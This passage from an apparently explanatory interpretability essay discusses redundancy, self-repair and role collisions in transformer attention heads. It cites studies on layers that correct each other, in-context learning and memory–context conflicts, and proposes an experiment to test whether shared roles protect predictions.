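The smaller model also shows that a role can move between heads during training. Disabling head 3.1 did more harm early in training, and disabling head 3.2 did more harm later. Disabling both lowered performance more consistently throughout. A removal experiment on the finished model would have missed the earlier importance of head 3.1.

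### Layers that correct each other

Self-repair happens when part of a model is artificially removed, but a related process operates in normal use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what consecutive layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, and it fell as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

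The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. It also isn't built into transformers, since in OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, it was missing 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

To test whether a layer responds to the previous one, Patrawala and colleagues varied the size of the previous layer's contribution from zero to double before it reached the next layer. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When the contribution was removed, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of what was missing, especially in early layers. The researchers caution that this response may be ordinary self-repair, with a different cause from the opposition.

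The correction depends on the direction of the change. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how Llama 3.1 8B would respond to small changes along different directions of the residual stream. Along some of the main directions in a layer's contribution, the next layer cancelled almost all of the change. Along others, it increased the change by about half. They suggest, but didn't test, that a layer adds several possible features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the end of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million".

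Doubling an output resembles a misfire more than removing it does, because it leaves the model with excess output to handle. But a doubled output keeps its original direction, while a misfiring head writes something different. The experiment also changed whole layers, and one head contributes only a small part of a layer's output. If later layers do remove a head's wrong output, that would protect the model whether or not other heads shared the role.

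### A missing output and a wrong one

Resample ablation rarely tests misfires, because it replaces a head's output with one the head produced for another, usually unrelated text, and that output rarely supports a strong competitor to the right answer. For example, replacing a name mover's output with one from an article about railways removes some support for "Mary" but adds none for "John". When a name mover misfires by attending to the wrong name in the same text, it takes support away from "Mary" and gives it to "John".

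It is also unclear whether compensation would start in that case. To find out what the backup heads respond to, McDougall and colleagues edited those heads' input so that it no longer reflected the change in how strongly the name movers promoted the right name. Most backup heads still responded to the removal in much the same way, so they must depend on some other part of the name movers' output. If a name mover still writes that part when it copies "John", the backup heads might stay inactive. Similarly, under the iterative inference hypothesis, a misfiring head might still signal that its task is complete.

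Removing a head can also be a harder test than a misfire. Rushing and Nanda warn that removal can put a model into internal states that no real text would produce, and training does not prepare the model for such states. Misfires occur on real text, so training may have limited the damage from frequent ones. A model could therefore tolerate its usual misfires better than the loss of a head, even though a wrong output is in principle more harmful than a missing one.

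## Testing the redundancy explanation against its rivals

A model can make the right prediction even when one of its heads misfires. Redundancy is one of at least five possible explanations, and some of the existing evidence fits several of them. Distinguishing between them requires an experiment for which they predict different results.

### Why a misfire might do no harm

Suppose the head that copies names and also tracks brackets attends mainly to the bracket in "(because she", and the model still refers to Mary correctly later. If redundancy is the reason, other heads copied the name.

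One rival explanation is that the two roles are rarely active at the same position. The model would then be reliable in ordinary text, where the roles seldom collide, but would make many errors on prompts written to force a collision. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 may be an example. Its roles for years, split words and line breaks are active at different kinds of token, so they would rarely compete for attention at one position.

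The wrong output may also lie along directions that no later component reads. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write its roles along distinguishable directions, but later components may still read those directions. A later layer that predicts when brackets close would read "bracket still open", which could change its prediction. Even if nothing reads the wrong output, part of the name signal is still missing.

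A third possibility is that later layers correct the misfire, much as self-repair restores part of what a removed head contributed. The model then wouldn't need other heads with the same role to avoid the error, but the error would appear if later layers couldn't respond to the misfire.

Finally, misfires may do more harm than the redundancy explanation assumes. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study of six language models in which correct answers to factual questions changed in over 60% of cases when other text came before the question, whether or not that text was relevant. This makes it risky to assume that irrelevant text leaves predictions intact, though the study doesn't show that any head acted on the wrong role.

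Sharing heads between tasks can also hurt performance. *Pay Better Attention to Attention* (2021) deals with models trained on several languages or subject areas at once, which can perform worse because the tasks compete for capacity. It proposes giving the model more heads than it uses at any one time and assigning each task its own subset, with some heads in common. But this interference arises between tasks that train the same weights, and it can occur without two roles conflicting in the same text.

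### Sharing without a protective purpose

Heads might share a role for reasons unrelated to protection. One head can carry only a limited amount of information from a token, so a model may use several to carry more. This would fit the low overlap that Bushnaq and colleagues measured between previous-token heads. If so, removing one head should lose information that the others don't carry.

Heads could also share roles by accident, because training rewards their total output and may settle on any division of the work that produces it. *Cascaded Head-colliding Attention* (2021) modifies attention so that when one head attends to a useful part of the text, the others become less likely to attend to it. This reduced redundancy and made better use of the model's parameters, which suggests some of the overlap in ordinary attention has little purpose. However, overlap that helps only when a head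 misfires would also look wasteful by this standard.

Both accounts are about how heads came to share a role, not whether sharing it protects the model's predictions. Even if two heads came to do the same thing by accident, one could still keep a prediction correct when the other fails.

### Heads tuned to one another

In one small model, heads share a role because of the model's training history. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character for the model to label. During training, one of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout.

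The model could therefore succeed in two ways. It could find the matching character in the text and copy its label, or it could learn during training which label belonged to the third character and copy that label from the text. It learned the first strategy early, then gradually replaced it with the second. "Coopetition", a blend of cooperation and competition, refers to the relationship between the two strategies.

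Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which attended to a label and copied it. The first layer changed, as its heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. When Singh and colleagues put the finished model's second layer into earlier versions of the model, behaviour barely changed in versions from after the initial stage of training. They also trained a network on data that only the first strategy could solve. It learned slowly from scratch but quickly when they gave it the finished second layer. The strategies seem to share heads because the same copying step is useful for both.

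All eight of these heads had nearly the same average attention pattern, so the copying role looks heavily duplicated. Each gave the correct label about 0.8 of its attention on average, though the heads differed considerably on individual sequences. Singh and colleagues tested whether this imperfect attention was a weakness by lowering the softmax temperature $T$ of one head at a time:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}/T}}$$

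Lowering the temperature sharpens a head's attention pattern. For example, halving the temperature changes weights of 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.94 and 0.06. Sharpening a head improved the model's performance when that head was the only active one in its layer, but often made it worse when all eight were active.

If the heads were independent copies whose effects simply added up, sharpening one should not have this effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads are tightly coupled and may store their rules in superposition, but they call the evidence preliminary.

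The result doesn't rule out redundancy, though. Suppose two heads each push the output towards the right label by 0.4 and a third pushes it towards the wrong one by 0.6. The right label wins by 0.2. If sharpening the third head raises its push to about 0.9, the wrong label wins. Heads may therefore offset each other's errors only while those errors are mild, though the experiment doesn't test this. If a head misfired and attended very strongly to the wrong token, the error could be too large for the other heads to offset.

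The study also includes prompts on which the two strategies give different answers. For example, if character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25, the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks for the label of X. The first strategy gives 25 and the second gives 24. Early in training the model's answers usually matched the first strategy, later they matched each about equally often, and by the end they matched the second.

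The eight heads do the same job under both strategies, and the first layer determines which of the two labels they attend to, so this conflict only resembles a collision between roles. Singh and colleagues also don't report removing some of the eight heads on these prompts, which would have shown whether the others helped to resolve the conflict.

### Moving a head's output into another prompt

A more direct way to imitate a misfire is to make a head write what it would have written in a different context. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 prompts for each type of task. The experiment had four stages:

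1. **Necessity.** Quirke set each head's output to zero and looked for heads whose loss harmed one type of task more than the others, then combined the best candidates into sets of five. With factual questions added as a control task, there were 18 combinations of model and task, and 13 of them yielded a clearly selective set.
2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier tried to identify the task from a set's output, and did so with 76–93% accuracy.
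3. **Repair.** After removing a head, Quirke restored its original output only in the prompt or only in the answer, to find out where the model needed it.
4. **Transfer.** Quirke took a head's output from a prompt that asked for one operation and put it into a matched prompt that asked for another, for example from addition into subtraction.

Clock times in Qwen looked especially promising, but the leading head's output seemed to carry general information about the source prompt, not an instruction to add. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for any other type of task. Restoring the leading head's output in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it in the answer repaired only 6%. When Quirke moved this head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the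 addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control whose source prompt had the same operation.

In other cases, the transferred output did almost nothing:

| Heads | Task | Damage repaired by restoring the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, head 0.5 | Properties of digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, head 6.4 | Comparisons | 104% | −0.02 |
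| Mistral, head 25.12 | Dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, all five selected heads | Dates | 98% | −0.006 |

Quirke ran the full transfer test with controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, leaving aside the factual questions. None of the tested heads cleanly transferred an operation.

Redundancy could explain why the transfer had no effect, since other heads might still signal the operation the prompt asks for. But Quirke chose heads whose removal did damage, so the others evidently don't replace everything these heads supply. A simpler explanation is that the chosen heads supply something both prompts need, such as information about the question's format, so a copy from either prompt works equally well. Later layers could also have overridden the transferred output. Quirke would have had to repeat the transfer with other heads removed or later layers frozen to separate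 these explanations.

The method may also miss real effects. As a check, Quirke took a vector known to represent a task and added it to Qwen's residual stream. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention did override the prompt, raising the success rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. However, this worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two models hadn't formed a compact signal that the intervention could replace. Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that the tested heads have a transferable role.

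### Conflicts between memory and context

Prompts that contradict what a model has learned create another kind of conflict. If a prompt gives Rome as the capital of France, for instance, the model could answer either Rome or Paris. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes "memory heads" in GPT-2 XL, which promote stored facts, and "context heads", which promote information from the prompt.

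*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) challenges this division. It identifies the four most effective context heads on prompts that replace one name with another, then tests them on prompts where the false claim is part of a coherent text. Two of the four behaved as memory heads on the second kind of prompt. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) concludes from such findings that changing one head may not reliably steer a model towards either memory or context.

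This is the closest known case in a language model to a head that switches roles while both are relevant. But the evidence for switching is how the predictions change when the head is removed, and a head that follows one rule could also make the stored answer more likely in one kind of text and less likely in another.

An informal experiment with a small Qwen model suggests that backups can disappear when rules conflict. The prompt listed a peach, an orange, a grape and a mango, then counted off three, and the model had to name the one left out. When the prompt counted the peach, orange and grape, removing every attention head in layer 12 left "mango" with 93% of its lead. When it counted the peach, mango and grape, removing the same heads eliminated the lead of "orange".

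This may be because repeating the original list gives the right answer in the first prompt and the wrong one in the second. One pair of prompts is weak evidence, but it shows why researchers should measure redundancy on prompts where a head's roles conflict.

No published experiment appears to have triggered two established roles of one head at the same position and measured how the other heads respond. Existing tests, such as Kissane and colleagues' test of head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small, usually examine each role separately.

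### A collision experiment

The missing experiment needs a head with two well-established roles that the same text can trigger. Head 1.4 in the four-layer model is a good candidate because its induction and indentation roles can both act on a line break followed by spaces, so a suitable piece of code could trigger both at once. Another is head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, which handles both succession and acronyms. Gould and colleagues call it the cleanest example of a polysemantic component they know of in a language model, and a phrase such as "the First Limited Corporation" could trigger either role.

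Let A be the role that the correct prediction requires, and B the head's other role. The researchers would write prompts that call for A, B, both or neither, and record three things:

- how much this head adds to the right token
- how much the other heads with role A add to it
- the margin between the right token and the token that B promotes.

Suppose three heads with role A each add 2 points to the right token, and the rest of the model gives the token promoted by B 1 point. If the tested head switches completely from A to B when both are active, the scores are:

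| Prompt calls for | Right token | Token promoted by B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Adding B to a prompt that calls for A lowers the margin by 4. Half of this is the wrong output, which also appears when B is active alone. The other half is the output that A has lost, and the following comparison isolates it:

$$I = (m_{\text{both}} - m_B) - (m_A - m_{\text{neither}}) = 4 - 6 = -2$$

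Here $m$ is the margin for each kind of prompt. If the two roles didn't interfere, $I$ would be zero. If the head gave A priority and ignored B's token, the margin for "both" would be 5 and $I$ would be +2. There would then be no misfire, and the prompts would be useless for the test.

The text that makes this head misfire might also affect other heads. To isolate the misfire's effect, the researchers could force the head to attend to A's token in the prompts that call for both roles. The errors that disappear are the ones the misfire caused.

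They would then repeat the comparison with the other A heads removed. In the example, the right token wins 2 to 1 without those heads if the tested head works, and loses 3 to 0 if it misfires. The misfire lowers the margin by 4 points whether or not the other heads are present, so that drop can't show whether they protect the prediction. The researchers need to count wrong predictions, using prompts where the tested head is enough by itself when it works. In a separate comparison, they should remove an equal number of heads that don't have role A. If misfires then cause just as many errors, the protection isn't specific to the heads that share the role.

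Some of the other A heads may be backups that become active only after a failure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to find such backups in transformer circuits.

The last condition tests whether later layers correct the head's errors. The researchers would first record what these layers write when the head attends to A's token. They would then let the head misfire while holding the later layers' outputs at the recorded values, so that those layers could not respond to the error.

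Head 12.0 suits this condition better than head 1.4 because Gould and colleagues measured head 12.0's direct contribution to the final logits. Head 1.4 may affect predictions mainly through later heads, in which case freezing all the later heads would hide both the harm from a misfire and any correction.

### What each explanation predicts

The last three columns of the table describe how many errors the misfire would cause in prompts that call for both roles:

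| Explanation | Collisions in ordinary text | Full model | Other A heads removed | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy protects the role | Common enough to matter | Few | Many | Few |
| The roles rarely occur together | Very rare | Many | Many | Many |
| Nothing reads the wrong output | Any frequency | Few | Few | Few |
| Later layers correct the misfire | Any frequency | Few | Few | Many |
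| Misfires cost accuracy | Common enough to matter | Many | Many | Many |

The prediction for unread output needs a separate version of the test, in which researchers add the head's output for role B to its normal output for role A. If they replaced the A output instead, its absence could cause errors even if nothing reads the B output.

The first column separates the two explanations that predict many errors in every condition. Researchers would have to fill it in by counting how often both roles are active at the same position in ordinary text. This frequency also determines whether adding more heads to a role would be worth the extra collisions.

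Real results might not match any single row. If other heads and later layers both help, errors would increase when either is disabled. If the other A heads lose their output on the same prompts, they have misfired too and can't protect the prediction. Removing heads can also trigger self-repair, so the researchers should remove the other A heads while later layers are frozen, which combines the last two conditions.

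This experiment could show that redundancy protects a role, but not that training produced the redundancy because it protects the role. To test that, researchers could train small models on datasets that differ in how often two roles collide. If redundancy is a response to misfires, models that meet more collisions should develop more surplus for the affected roles, at least while the benefit of the extra heads outweighs the capacity they use. If redundancy is an accident, the surplus shouldn't depend on the collision rate.

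### Confounds

Removing heads can put the model in unnatural states, and some errors in this experiment may come from those states rather than from misfires. This objection applies especially to setting a head's output to zero, as Quirke did. A less disruptive option is to replace the output with the same head's output at the same position in a matched prompt that doesn't call for role A.

The other A heads may also be polysemantic, and Kadem and Zheng warn that the damage from removing such a head is hard to attribute to any one of its functions. Instead of removing the head, researchers could redirect its attention to the first token only at the position where the roles conflict, as was done with head 1.4.

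The prompts are another source of error. Adding a trigger for role B also adds words, moves later tokens and may change the subject of the text. The formula for $I$ removes these effects if they are additive, but not if they interact with role A.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, dealt with a similar problem when studying how GPT-2 responds to corrupted text. Before restoring a head's original output, they made sure the clean and corrupted texts had the same number of tokens so that positions would correspond. They also found that replacements chosen to confuse the model did more damage than random replacements at the same positions, so matching the number of changed tokens is not enough to make two prompts comparable.

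The collision experiment needs a control like Quirke's same-operation prompts. For each trigger of role B, the researchers could make a change of the same length at the same position that doesn't activate B in the tested head. In code, for example, they could replace the line break that triggers the indentation role with one that has too little indentation to trigger it. If this change harms predictions just as much, the collision isn't responsible for the damage.
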